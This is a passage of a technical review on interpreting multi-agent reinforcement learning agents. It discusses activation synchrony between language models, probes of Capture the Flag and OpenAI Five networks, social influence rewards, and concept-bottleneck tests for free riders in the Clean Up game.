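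Their measure, SyncR², indicates how well one model's activations predict the other's on its next turn. For each layer of model A and each layer of model B, they fitted a ridge regression and calculated how much of the variation in B's activations the regression explained in conversations not used to fit it. They kept the best score for each layer of A, counted negative scores as zero and averaged over the layers. They did the same from B to A and averaged the two results. Two copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.75.

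SyncR² fell when one of the models read the dialogue but did not have to reply. It also fell sharply when the researchers matched a model's activations with its co-player's from one or more turns later than usual. Another language model, acting as judge, gave pairs with a higher SyncR² better marks for social performance. The correlation was 0.88 for Mistral pairs, 0.99 for Llama pairs and 0.89 for mixed pairs.

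Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that synchrony may arise because each model represents the other's mental states or predicts what it will do next. A simpler explanation is that the synchrony comes from the text of the conversation. Just before a model replies, its activations already contain information about what it will write, and reading that reply then affects the other model's activations. A model that only reads is not preparing a reply, so its activations should predict less. Both controls would therefore have given the results they did even if neither model represented the other's mind.

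The correlations are also weaker evidence of a link with social performance than they appear. There are only six pairs of Llama models, and the newer models had both higher synchrony and better marks. Controlling for the models' ability to follow instructions reduced the correlation for the Llama pairs from 0.99 to 0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with six pairs. The correlation was still 0.81 for the Mistral pairs and 0.71 for the mixed pairs. The researchers note that they have not tested whether the link is causal, which would require intervening on the activations.

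In one of their results, synchrony was higher when the two characters had a closer relationship, on a scale from strangers to romantic partners. This seems to conflict with the idea that shared activity doesn't depend on goodwill. However, the comparison excluded scenarios such as bargaining, in which the characters are always strangers. It shows that friends were more synchronized than strangers in everyday encounters, but not how either compares with rivals who have a strong reason to follow each other's moves closely.

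### Using brain structure to design agents

A shared dimension is defined for a pair of agents, so it may change when one of them meets a new partner. In mice, it changes only partially. Zhang and colleagues tracked the same neurons while a mouse interacted with two different partners, and in inhibitory neurons the weights of the shared dimensions were more similar across partners than expected by chance.

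The UCLA dissertation *Learning to work with others* based its two-headed agents, which coped better with new social situations, on different findings. In the mouse brain, separate patterns of activity process information about the animal itself and about its partner, and the partner's location is represented relative to the animal (in egocentric coordinates). The dissertation's network therefore has two attention heads and an egocentric view. It also generalized better than a convolutional network, a standard design for processing images.

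The chaser's input gives both agents' positions as fixed tiles on the grid, so an explorer one tile to the left produces a different input for each tile the chaser might occupy. An egocentric view could help because an explorer one tile to the left would always produce the same input, and what the agent learns in one place would apply everywhere. The separate heads might help for another reason, since they could let the agent adjust to an unfamiliar co-player without changing how it processes the rest of the scene. Training agents with one head and two heads on the same egocentric view would separate these effects. Silencing the head that focuses on the co-player, first with a familiar co-player and then with a new one, would show whether that head plays the same role with both.

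## Team play in Capture the Flag and Dota 2

In a team game, teammates share the goal of winning, but training may still reward each player mainly for its own actions. Two large systems that became famous in 2019, DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents and OpenAI Five, learned to play team games. Both are old by the standards of current AI, but their developers wrote unusually detailed accounts of what the recurrent networks contained.

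### Two hundred questions about a game of Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the Capture the Flag agents. A version of this preprint appeared in *Science* in 2019. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a map they have never seen. To score, a player must touch the flag in the opponents' base and carry it home while its own team's flag is in place. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to their own base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying.

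Each Capture the Flag agent sees only an 84-by-84-pixel image from its own viewpoint. Its hidden state comes from two recurrent networks, one that updates at every step and one that updates every 5 to 20 steps. DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents together, each for about 450,000 games, with teammates and opponents drawn from the same population.

To find out what the hidden state contained, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?". They asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 questions. For each question, they trained a linear probe to predict its answer from the hidden state, using 4.5 million game situations and the true answers from the game engine.

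Each probe's score was the area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a random moment when the answer is yes than to a random moment when it is no. Guessing scores 50%. The probe for whether both flags were lying loose on the map scored 91%. A probe for the same question scored 70% on a simpler agent that had trained only against copies of itself.

The average score rose over training. Probes could first decode information about the agent's own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and the teammate's situation. This order makes sense if a network keeps information that helps it earn reward, since an agent that can't yet find a flag has little use for its partner's location.

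The comparison also included an untrained network with random weights, a control the landmark experiment lacked. The scores that rose with training therefore reflect something the agents learned. They do not measure how much computation the network had to do, because the screen displays the status of the flags.

### A unit for the teammate's flag

Some of this information was in single units. To find them, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 games, or 450,000 steps, and looked for the one unit and cut-off value that best separated yes from no. They called the unit "distinctly selective" if this rule was right more than 97% of the time. The final agent had four such units and the simpler agent had two.

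One unit was active if and only if the teammate was holding the opponents' flag. Another indicated whether an opponent was holding the agent's own flag. After 45,000 games the network already represented the information across many units, and a single unit for it appeared at around 200,000 games.

The 97% threshold is less strict than it sounds. If a teammate held the flag in only 2% of the steps, a rule that always answered no would be right 98% of the time. The plots of each unit's activation in the different situations are better evidence.

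The researchers used a saliency analysis to measure how strongly each pixel affected the activation of one of these units, which encodes whether an opponent holds the flag. This gives some idea of where the unit gets its information. At first the unit was sensitive to the opponent with the flag, and two steps later to both opponents. After the agent's team had tagged the carrier and returned the flag, the unit was sensitive to the on-screen display.

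Jaderberg and colleagues did not silence any units, so they can't say whether the policy used the unit for the teammate's flag. A probe may read information that makes no difference to behaviour, as Cao's failed injection showed.

### Following a teammate

In a different analysis, Jaderberg and colleagues looked for recurring behaviours. They cut recorded games into two-second pieces and described each of the 30 steps in a piece by 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether the teammate was visible, which room the agent was in and who had each flag. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, reduced each piece to 128 numbers. A second algorithm sorted 400,000 of the compressed pieces into 32 clusters, and the researchers looked at what the play in a cluster had in common.

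Three of the clusters corresponded to tactics that human players also use:

- Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.
- Waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear came early. Only agents with the two-speed recurrent network did this.
- Defending the home base was most common late in training.

These clusters describe behaviour, because every feature the neural network compressed came from the game engine rather than the agent's activations. The cluster names are also interpretations. An agent that "follows" its teammate might be reacting to the teammate, or both might be heading for the same base by the same corridor.

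An experiment could combine the two analyses by silencing the unit for the teammate's flag in an agent from the middle of training and checking whether the agent stops following flag carriers. If it does, the unit is part of the mechanism for following. If the final agent has the same unit but rarely follows anyone, the unit must by then do something else or nothing.

The most direct test of teamwork also measured only behaviour. In a version of the game without opponents, pairs of the full agent scored 37 flags per match, compared with 23 for pairs without the two-speed network and 14 for the game's built-in scripted players. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the difference to a coordination strategy, but agents that find their way through mazes faster would also score more flags, even without coordinating.

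### Forecasts from inside OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five "heroes" each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. It beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A game lasts about 45 minutes and involves about 20,000 decisions per hero.

Five networks with the same weights controlled the five heroes. Each had its own hidden state of 4,096 units, but they received nearly identical observations, and part of each network's processed input was pooled across all five before it reached the recurrent layer. Comparing their hidden states, as Zhang and colleagues did for the chaser and the explorer, would therefore provide little evidence about teamwork.

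Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent plans to attack a tower or just does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. Towers are defensive buildings that a team must usually destroy to reach the enemy base. Small networks trained on the agent's hidden state predicted which buildings each hero would help destroy, which team would win, and how each hero's wealth would rank within its team.

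Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, explain how these predictors learned about events minutes away although training used slices of only 34 seconds. Let *x*ₜ be 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. The target for the predictor is

*y*ₜ = max(*γ* *y*ₜ₊₁, *x*ₜ), with *γ* = 1 − 1/900

The target is 1 just before the event and shrinks with each step further back. OpenAI Five made 7.5 decisions per second, so the target is about 0.78 at 30 seconds before a tower falls and about 0.61 at 60 seconds before. If the slice ends before anything happens, the predictor's forecast at the end of the slice replaces the missing value. The update for *Q* fills in the unseen future the same way.

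Raiman and colleagues tested the predictors on 1,000 games that the system played against itself. Forecasts improved and came earlier as the agent trained. Correct forecasts of a building's destruction typically came 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Forecasts about the team's own targets were best after 10,000 versions of the network, while those about the enemy's targets were still improving at 56,000.

The slower improvement in predicting the enemy is plausible, because much of what the enemy does is out of view. But the enemy in these games was another copy of the agent, so the network may have forecast enemy attacks with the same features it used to forecast its own. Cao raised the same worry about agents that share weights.

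### Forecast or plan?

In the first game against OG, the predictors indicated an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, the forecast included a tower at the edge of the enemy base until a human player came to defend it. When two heroes approached another tower, their forecasts for it rose, then dropped to zero as opponents chased them away. Half a minute later, computer-controlled soldiers, which accompany each team, destroyed the tower.

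Forecasts also differed between heroes. When one or two of the five were predicted not to join an attack, the replay showed them busy elsewhere on the map.

Raiman and colleagues call these results "empirical evidence of planning future objectives 30-90 seconds ahead of time". The results show that the hidden state contains information about the team's next targets, but not that this information guides the agent's actions, as a plan would. A spectator who sees five heroes walking towards a damaged tower can also forecast an attack. The changes in the forecasts are consistent with both planning and reacting. When a defender arrives, an agent with a plan would revise it, but an agent that only reacts to what is in front of it would also become less likely to attack.

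The evidence is harder to judge because the predictors were networks with several layers rather than linear probes, so they could do some of the forecasting themselves. Neither OpenAI paper reports how well the same predictors would have done on the observations alone. Predictions improved during training, which partly makes up for this because it suggests that the recurrent network learned to keep information that it did not keep at first.

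The researchers read the hidden state but did not change it. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues changed the decoded plan, and the agent followed the new route. A similar test in Dota 2 would be to replace a hero's forecast for one tower with a forecast for another and see where the hero goes.

Two of the predictors influenced play, but only because OpenAI connected them to other programs. These programs used the forecast of each hero's wealth to decide which hero bought items for the whole team, and the forecast of the winner to choose the heroes before the game.

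### Team spirit

OpenAI Five also had a setting that determined how far each hero's reward depended on its teammates. Berner and colleagues call it "team spirit". If *ρ*ᵢ is what hero *i* earns and *ρ̄* is the average over the five heroes, then the hero is credited with

*r*ᵢ = (1 − *τ*)*ρ*ᵢ + *τρ̄*

where *τ* is the team spirit, from 0 to 1. Suppose one hero earns 10 and the others earn nothing, so the average is 2. At a setting of 0.3, the hero gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and each teammate gets 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The total is still 10. (A separate step, left out here, subtracts the average reward of the enemy team.)

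The setting also determines when it pays to help. If a hero gives up *c* so that one teammate gains *b*, its credited reward changes by

−(1 − *τ*)*c* + *τ*(*b* − *c*)/5

This is positive only if *b*/*c* is greater than 5/*τ* − 4. The last column below gives this threshold.

| Team spirit | Credit to the hero that earns 10 | Credit to each teammate | Teammate's gain needed to repay a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
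| 0 | 10 | 0 | No gain is enough |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With team spirit set to 0.3, the team faces a social dilemma: a hero that gives up 1 so that a teammate gains 5 loses reward, although all five heroes would be better off if everyone did the same. At 0.8 the same act increases the hero's reward, and at 1 no such dilemma remains.

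Even when team spirit is 0, the heroes are not entirely selfish. In Berner and colleagues' list of rewards, every hero on the team receives the reward for a win or a destroyed tower, whoever did the work. Team spirit redistributes only individual rewards, such as those for gold and experience and the penalty for dying, so their description of this setting as "every hero for themselves" is accurate only for those.

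OpenAI introduced the setting to make learning easier, not to study cooperation. When heroes share all rewards, each hero's reward depends heavily on what the other four do, so it is hard to learn which of its own actions were good. OpenAI Five therefore started training with the setting at 0.3 and ended at 1. In short test runs, a setting of 0 gave the fastest progress at first, but 0.5 soon overtook it.

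### Comparing selfish and sharing networks

Comparing networks trained at different team spirit settings could show what selfishness looks like inside a network, because the game, architecture and learning algorithm are the same and the rewards differ by a known amount. The test runs produced such networks, but Berner and colleagues compared only how well they played. The work on the predictors doesn't compare them either. It follows one agent through training, and OpenAI's published schedule for a rerun of the system raised team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 during training. But the agent was also becoming far more skilled, so a change in its hidden state could not be attributed to the setting.

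A fair comparison would need equally skilled networks given the same recorded games as input. As with the agents that waited at their ports, the value estimates would only forecast each hero's own reward. A teammate's reward of 10 would add 0.6 to an accurate estimate at a setting of 0.3 and 2 at a setting of 1. The best moments to look for units specific to sharing would be those when a hero can take some gold or leave it to a teammate who needs it more.

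For a short time, OpenAI picked one of four team spirit values at random for each Dota 2 game and gave the network a list of 128 learned numbers specific to that value. A researcher could have altered only those numbers and observed how the hidden state and actions changed. OpenAI decided that the variation wasn't helping and fixed the input at one of the four lists.

A team member later found that setting all 128 leftover numbers to zero made the agent better, with a win rate of about 55% against the unchanged version, while random changes made it worse. Berner and colleagues could not explain this. By then the numbers no longer varied with the reward and worked as a constant added to the next layer, so the result is not evidence about selfishness.

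The Capture the Flag agents had a similar setting that nobody chose by hand. Each agent had its own reward for each of 13 events, with separate rewards for capturing the flag and for a teammate capturing it. Agents that lost too often copied the network and rewards of better agents, with small random changes. Some agents may therefore have come to value a teammate's success more than other agents did. Jaderberg and colleagues plot how three of the 13 rewards developed, but none of these concerns a teammate.

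### Herds without a reward for herding

Researchers have also studied why agents in larger groups gather together when nothing rewards them for it. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained predators and prey that move around a flat area. Each agent observes at most the six nearest predators and the six nearest prey. A predator gains 1 when it touches a prey, and the prey loses 1. The only other rewards are small penalties for using energy and, in the version with walls, for touching the walls. In an open area with predators, the prey nevertheless learned to move closer together and face the same way.

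The analysis began with SHAP, an attribution method that divides a network's output among its inputs. In data from 50 prey, the position of the nearest predator had the largest effect on how a prey turned. Mi and colleagues then retrained the prey without some of their inputs. Prey that could not see which way their neighbours were facing still formed groups, but those without relative positions did not coordinate.

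Next, they drew an Agent Response Map. They froze the game at one moment, placed an imaginary prey at each point of the area in turn, and recorded how sharply the network would make it turn there. The real agents could not see the imaginary prey. The maps showed that the turning response changed abruptly along the lines equally far from the two nearest predators, which form the boundary of a Voronoi diagram. The real prey gathered on these lines and returned to them after the predators had moved or the researchers had pushed the prey away.

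This gives a simple account of how prey that only save themselves can form a herd and look as if they are cooperating. Suppose predators are at 0 and 10 on a line. A prey at 4 flees the nearer predator by moving right, while a prey at 6 moves left. Both end up near 5, although neither was trying to join the other.

Mi and colleagues go further and conclude that agents "implicitly learn geometric structure". They study the networks' inputs and outputs, much like feeding invented histories to a prisoner's dilemma agent, and don't examine the hidden activations. The abrupt change may also come partly from the input format. The network receives the predators in order of distance, so a different predator moves into first place at the boundary. A network that turns away from whichever predator is listed first would produce the same line without representing any boundary. Retraining the prey with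 the predators listed in a fixed order would show how much of the pattern depends on the ordering.

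## Free riding and signalling in the Clean Up game

In the Clean Up game, several agents live beside an orchard and a river, and each earns reward only for the apples it eats itself. Pollution builds up in the river and slows the growth of new apples, and if it gets high enough, none grow. An agent can clean the river, but it has to leave the orchard to do so, and the apples that grow as a result go to whichever agent reaches them first. Each agent therefore gains by letting others clean, but if none of them clean, the apples run out. This makes Clean Up a social dilemma, in which an agent that eats without cleaning is a free rider.

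Counting who cleans and who eats is enough to spot a free rider, but not to tell whether its behaviour depends on what the cleaner does. The free rider may watch the cleaner and time its trips to the orchard accordingly, or it may never have learned to clean. Researchers have looked for this dependence by measuring how far one agent's actions shift another's choices, and by building a concept bottleneck into the network.

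### Measuring influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents in Clean Up an extra reward for influencing their co-players. To calculate the influence of agent *k* on co-player *j* at one step, they proceed as follows:

1. Record the probabilities of *j*'s possible actions, given what *k* actually did.
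2. Replace *k*'s action with alternatives, keep everything else that *j* observes and remembers the same, and record *j*'s probabilities each time.
3. Average the probabilities over *k*'s possible actions, weighting each by how likely *k* was to take it. This average describes how *j* would act if it took no account of *k*'s choice.
4. Measure how far the probabilities from the first step lie from this average.

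Summed over all co-players, the influence of agent *k* is

*c*ₖ = Σⱼ *D*[ *p*(*a*ⱼ | *a*ₖ, *s*ⱼ) ‖ *p*(*a*ⱼ | *s*ⱼ) ]

where *a* stands for an action, *s*ⱼ for what *j* observes, and the second distribution is the average from step 3. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, *D*[*p* ‖ *q*] = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*). It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

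Suppose a co-player cleans with probability 0.8 after agent *k* gives a signal and 0.2 without the signal, and *k* signals half the time. The co-player's average probability of cleaning is then 0.5, and the influence of the signal is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19 nats

Staying silent has the same influence, because it moves the co-player just as far in the other direction. This changes if *k* signals less often:

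| How often *k* signals | Influence of signalling | Influence of silence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of steps | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10% of steps | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

A rare signal has a large effect each time *k* sends it, but *k* has more influence on average if it signals on about half the steps. In the long run, this average equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other.

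### An agent that signalled by moving

In their first experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave the influence reward to only some agents. These influencers chose their actions first, and the other agents' recurrent networks received those actions as input, even when the influencer was out of view. Groups with influencers eventually collected more total reward than groups of standard agents. They also did better than groups whose members received each other's actions but no reward for influence, so the extra information alone does not explain the gain. The same was true in Harvest, another social dilemma about a limited supply of apples.

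Jaques and colleagues then watched games played by their best agents. In one game of Clean Up with a single influencer, the other agents wandered about while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple. At one moment of high influence, it set off towards an apple that a second agent could not see. This movement signalled to the second agent that an apple was nearby, and the second agent's action probabilities changed. At another moment, the influencer stood still, which signalled to an agent cleaning the river that no apples had appeared yet.

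Nobody designed this code. The reward for influence explains why the influencer stopped wandering, since aimless steps would have made its movements less informative. The evidence that the second agent used the signal is fairly direct, because the measure compares its responses to different actions by the influencer in an otherwise identical situation. But Jaques and colleagues describe only selected moments in selected games, and they do not report how many influencers developed such a code.

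### Influence that helps and influence that exploits

Rewards enter the formula for influence only through the policies they produced. If the co-player in the example cleaned with probability 0.2 after the signal and 0.8 without it, the influence would still be 0.19 nats, and it would be the same whether the cleaner got some of the apples afterwards or *k* ate them all. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another non-cooperatively, and that the outcome may depend on the game and on the weight given to influence.

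They argue that messages avoid this problem. In a second experiment, agents could send each other symbols with no fixed meaning, and the influence reward trained only the part of the network that chose the symbols. The part that chose movements learned only from the reward for apples. A co-player can ignore a symbol, unlike an agent blocking its path, so it should learn to respond only to symbols that help it earn reward.

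The results mostly agree with this. In Clean Up, the symbols worked best when influence was the only reward for sending them. An agent's influence exceeded its own average on fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that listeners responded selectively. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more open to influence also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest. Some of this correlation could come from differences between training runs, since a successful run may produce both responsive listeners and many apples.

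Even a message that helps its listener can support an unequal arrangement. An honest "no apples yet" saves a cleaner a wasted trip to the orchard, but it also keeps the cleaner at the river while the sender waits by the trees for the next apple. Both may do better than they would without the message, much as Press and Dyson's extortionate player leaves its co-player slightly better off than under mutual defection. Jaques and colleagues point out that their agents meet repeatedly, so a sender that lies loses its influence. A lying sender might keep its influence if the agents met only once.

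### Coordination that was not there

The counterfactual step matters because agents' actions can be correlated even when the agents don't influence each other. Grupen found an example with three pursuers chasing an evader. He used a simpler measure of influence, the mutual information between one agent's action and another's action on the next step. Pursuers trained with his method learned to catch an evader twice as fast as themselves, and their mutual information reached up to 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other methods he tested.

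One of those other methods had each pursuer run straight at the evader and ignore its teammates. Its score rose as the pursuers became slower, though it should have stayed the same at every speed. In games where the pursuers moved at 0.4 times the evader's speed, Grupen found that they sometimes formed a triangle around it for as long as 60 steps. The evader zigzagged inside the triangle, and all three pursuers turned with it. He calls this "phantom coordination".

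The measure of Jaques and colleagues would give these pursuers a score of zero, because a pursuer that ignores its teammates does not change its action when a teammate's action changes but everything it observes stays the same. Calculating this score requires access to the policy of the agent being influenced. In a third experiment, Jaques and colleagues removed this requirement by giving each agent a second network that learned to predict its co-players' actions. The agent used these predictions to estimate its own influence. The groups still collected more reward than standard agents, but errors in the predictions cause errors in the measured influence.

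### Credit without rewards

In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) ask whether it is possible to tell from policies alone which agents are helping. They start from instrumental empowerment, the idea that certain conditions, such as having many options, are useful for almost any goal. They argue that an agent often benefits from a situation in which it can be sure what to do, and that having more options is not always better.

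In their example, two agents must both reach a target. A lock blocks one agent's path to the left, so its policy favours going down. The other agent then opens the lock by stepping on a key. The first agent now has another option, yet its policy becomes more certain because left is clearly best. If the key had opened some other lock, it would have added options that wouldn't help the agent reach the target.

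Entropy measures this uncertainty. Suppose the blocked agent's probabilities are 0.6 for down and 0.4 for left before the lock opens, and 0.1 and 0.9 afterwards. The entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, falls from 0.67 to 0.33 nats, and the agent that stepped on the key gets credit for the difference.

When several agents act at once, it is unclear whose action caused the change, so Selmonaj and colleagues apply the actions one at a time. After each action, they recalculate the policies of the agents whose actions they have not yet applied, and raise or lower the score of the agent that just acted. They repeat this for every possible order and average over the game. The method adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players according to their average contributions. Another part of the score is higher for actions that bring agents' preferences into line. They test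 for this by swapping two agents' positions and comparing what each would do.

They call the result the Intended Cooperation Value, and report that it gives credit to behaviour that makes success more likely. Despite its name, the value does not show that an agent intended to cooperate. An agent that stepped on the key by accident would get the same credit as one that meant to open the lock.

A co-player's certainty can also rise for unwelcome reasons. If an agent in Clean Up eats the last apple, a co-player that was undecided between the orchard and the river may now be certain to clean. The co-player's entropy falls, so this part of the score would be higher for the agent that emptied the orchard. Certainty is a better guide in games where all the agents have the same goal.

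### Policies that pass through named concepts

Influence measures treat each policy as a box with inputs and outputs. Grupen instead built a concept bottleneck into the policy itself. One network, *f*, estimates the concepts *ĉ* from an agent's observation *o*, and another, *π*, chooses the action *a*:

*ĉ* = *f*(*o*), then *a* ~ *π*(*a* | *ĉ*)

In Clean Up, the concepts are the agents' positions and the directions they face, the position of the nearest pollution and that of the nearest apple. The game supplies the true values during training. The network learns by minimising

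*L* = *L*(reward) + *λ* Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*c*ⱼ, *ĉ*ⱼ)

The first term is the ordinary loss of PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The second adds up the errors in the agent's concept estimates, using squared error for numbers and log loss for yes-or-no questions. Suppose an agent estimates a coordinate as 5 when it is 3, and gives a probability of 0.9 that its partner has a tomato, which the partner does. The errors are 4 and about 0.11, and with *λ* at 0.1 they add about 0.41 to the loss. The agent gets no reward for accurate estimates, so it has no incentive to seek out places where estimating is easy.

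Grupen overwrites the agents' concept estimates during play, in the simplest case by setting them to zero, and measures how much reward the agents lose. Unlike with ablation, the experimenter knows in advance what each unit should represent. If an agent's reward does not drop when all its estimates about a co-player are wrong, its policy does not depend on them.

He tested this first in Collaborative Cooking, a version of Overcooked in which two agents share all rewards. They earn 20 for each soup they deliver and 1 for some of the intermediate steps. One kitchen had a full set of tools and ingredients on each side, so agents could work together or separately. One of the ten pairs he trained there divided the work, with one agent carrying tomatoes and the other dishes. Overwriting what these agents estimated about each other destroyed their performance. In another pair, each agent cooked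 on its own side, and the same intervention did not hurt their performance. In a kitchen where neither agent could reach everything it needed, the intervention cut every pair's reward to almost zero.

Grupen also overwrote the concepts one at a time. For the agents that worked together, the reward fell only when he overwrote the direction that the partner was facing. Because a meaningless input can make any network fail, he repeated the test with estimates that the agents often produced in normal play, and the reward still fell. When he trained new agents without this concept, they came to rely on whether the partner was holding soup. Grupen suggests that such narrow conventions are one reason agents fail with unfamiliar partners, as the agents in the landmark game did with Sheldon agents.

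The method can also identify agents' roles. In a two-against-two Capture the Flag game, one red agent's performance depended on its estimates of itself, one opponent and its own flag, while the other's depended on its estimates of both flags and every agent. Grupen interpreted the first as a defender and the second as an attacker, and recordings of the games supported this.

### Lazy agents and free riders

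If all rewards are shared, an agent can collect them while doing nothing. Grupen calls such an agent "lazy" and tests for it by overwriting an agent's concepts about itself, such as its own position. An agent can hardly do useful work without correct information about its position, so the team's reward should fall if the agent was contributing. In three example pairs, the reward fell sharply when both agents worked, slightly when only one worked but they shared a workspace, and not at all when one of them never moved.

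This test would miss a free rider in Clean Up. A free rider is busy eating apples, so it would eat fewer if it lost track of its own position. Its reward would fall, and perhaps the group's total would too. Finding free riders would require disabling each agent in turn and measuring only the other agents' rewards. Those rewards should fall if the disabled agent is a cleaner, and stay the same or even rise if it is a free rider.

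Grupen recorded each agent's reward under every intervention in Clean Up, which is part of the data such a test needs. He used it to look for dependence between agents. Agents 1 and 2 seemed at first to be coordinating, because when he overwrote concepts, their rewards rose and fell together, they stood still more often, and they ended up closer to each other.

He then looked for interventions with similar effects. Each intervention gives a list of numbers, one for each agent's average reward. If overwriting one concept changed three agents' rewards by −5, 0 and −3, and overwriting another did the same, the two would be linked. An intervention that changed them by 0, −4 and 0 would not. Grupen found the links by lasso regression, which predicts each list *x* from the other lists *X* by minimising

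‖*x* − *Xβ*‖² + *α*Σ|*βᵢ*|

The penalty sets most of the coefficients *βᵢ* to zero, and those that remain are the links.

The strong link was between two of agent 1's own concepts, the nearest pollution and the direction agent 4 was facing. Agent 4 kept leaving the orchard to clean the river. Agent 1 apparently used both concepts to decide when to move into the part of the orchard agent 4 had left and eat the new apples there. When Grupen overwrote either concept, agent 1 lost its way and collided with agent 2, which explains why their rewards had moved together even though no link connected their concepts about each other.

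This is a good example of a free rider whose behaviour depends on a particular cleaner, but the statistics only partly support that interpretation. Each list contains only one reward per agent, and there are many interventions to compare, so some links will arise by chance. Grupen found the same link when he used idle time and the distances between agents instead of rewards, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But a link between two concepts of the same agent may mean only that the policy needs both and fails in the same way without either. An agent that took turns with agent 4, and went to clean whenever agent 4 came back, would also need to know which way agent 4 was facing. Only the record of who cleaned and who ate can show whether agent 1 was exploiting agent 4 or taking turns with it.

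Grupen also gave agents a reward of 0.01 for cleaning, compared with 1 for an apple, because they otherwise took much longer to learn to clean. An agent would have to clean 100 times to make up for one missed apple, so it still has an incentive to free ride. But because cleaning is rewarded directly, the cleaner's behaviour is not evidence that agents learn to clean for the sake of later apples.

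### What the concepts cost

Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values of *λ*, from 0.01 to 10. Policies with *λ* up to 0.5 earned about as much as those trained without the concept loss. Performance fell above 0.75, and at 5 or more it dropped to zero in every game except the easiest kitchen. At such values, training adjusts the network's weights almost entirely to improve its estimates rather than to earn reward.

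Grupen concludes that agents can be interpretable without any loss of performance. However, the policies he compared them with had the same architecture, including the narrow layer. The comparison therefore shows whether giving that layer fixed meanings reduces performance, but not whether forcing every decision through it does. A network with no such layer might do better. The method also requires someone to choose the concepts beforehand, and a game that can supply their true values.

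### Concept models for cooperative tasks

Several more recent systems, all from Nanjing University, apply related ideas to teams with a shared reward. The systems were tested on Level-Based Foraging, in which agents collect food and sometimes need each other's help, and on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. They differ in which part of the system is interpretable.

Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put it in the mixer. This is a network that combines the agents' individual action values into one value for the team during training. Each of their 16 concepts has a probability *p* of being active, and contributes

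*Q̂* = *p* *Q*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *Q*⁻

where *Q*⁺ and *Q*⁻ are two different weighted combinations of the agents' values. If *Q*⁺ is 10, *Q*⁻ is 2 and *p* is 0.1, the concept contributes 2.8. An expert who thinks that the concept is active can set *p* to 1, which raises the contribution to 10.

A trained agent chooses its actions from its own values, which it computes before the mixer combines them. Overwriting a concept in the mixer therefore changes the estimated value of the team's actions but not the agent's own values. Unlike Grupen's interventions, this can't show whether an agent depends on its partner, though Ge and colleagues present it as a way to diagnose failures of cooperation. The meaning of the concepts is also uncertain. Ge and colleagues describe them as supervised, but the training loss they give contains only the error in the team's value and no comparison with labels.

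Sun and colleagues put their learned concepts inside each agent, on the path to its actions. During training, each agent must be able to rebuild its observation from its concepts, and a shared summary of all the agents' concepts must be enough to rebuild the full state of the game. The action values are

*Qᵢ* = *w* Σₖ (*α*ₖ + *β*ₖ)*c*ₖ + *b*

where *α*ₖ is the importance of concept *k* given the shared summary and *β*ₖ its importance in combination with the other agents' concepts. Since the summary draws on every agent, changing one agent's concept can change another agent's action directly. This would make the system a natural place to test for dependence between agents, though the learned weights by themselves show only which concepts the calculation emphasises.

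*High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the mixer's arithmetic readable without using concepts. A simple mixer adds up the agents' values, so a pair can't be worth more than the sum of its members. Suppose the team's value is instead *Q*₁ + *Q*₂ + 0.5*Q*₁*Q*₂. If both agents have a value of 2, the team's value is 6, of which 2 comes from the product term. Ten agents have 1,023 possible combinations, too many to learn one by one. Xu and colleagues obtain them from continued fractions (fractions nested inside fractions), so the number of weights grows only in proportion to the number of agents. The coefficients then indicate which groups the mixer scores higher together than separately.

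All three teams report performance that matches or exceeds that of less transparent methods, but none of their tasks is a social dilemma. Because the agents share a reward, an agent can be lazy or coordinate badly, but it cannot gain at its teammates' expense. A concept that Ge and colleagues associate with cooperation could therefore just as well represent coordination.

### When a concept carries more than its label

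Leakage is the main objection to concept bottlenecks, and a tiny error in an estimate is enough to cause it. Suppose the correct position is 3, and an agent outputs 3.00 when the river is clean and 3.02 when it is dirty. The squared error of 3.02 is 0.0004, so the concept loss hardly changes, but the second network can still learn to use the difference. An experimenter who overwrites "position" would then also remove information about the river and draw the wrong conclusion about what the policy needs.

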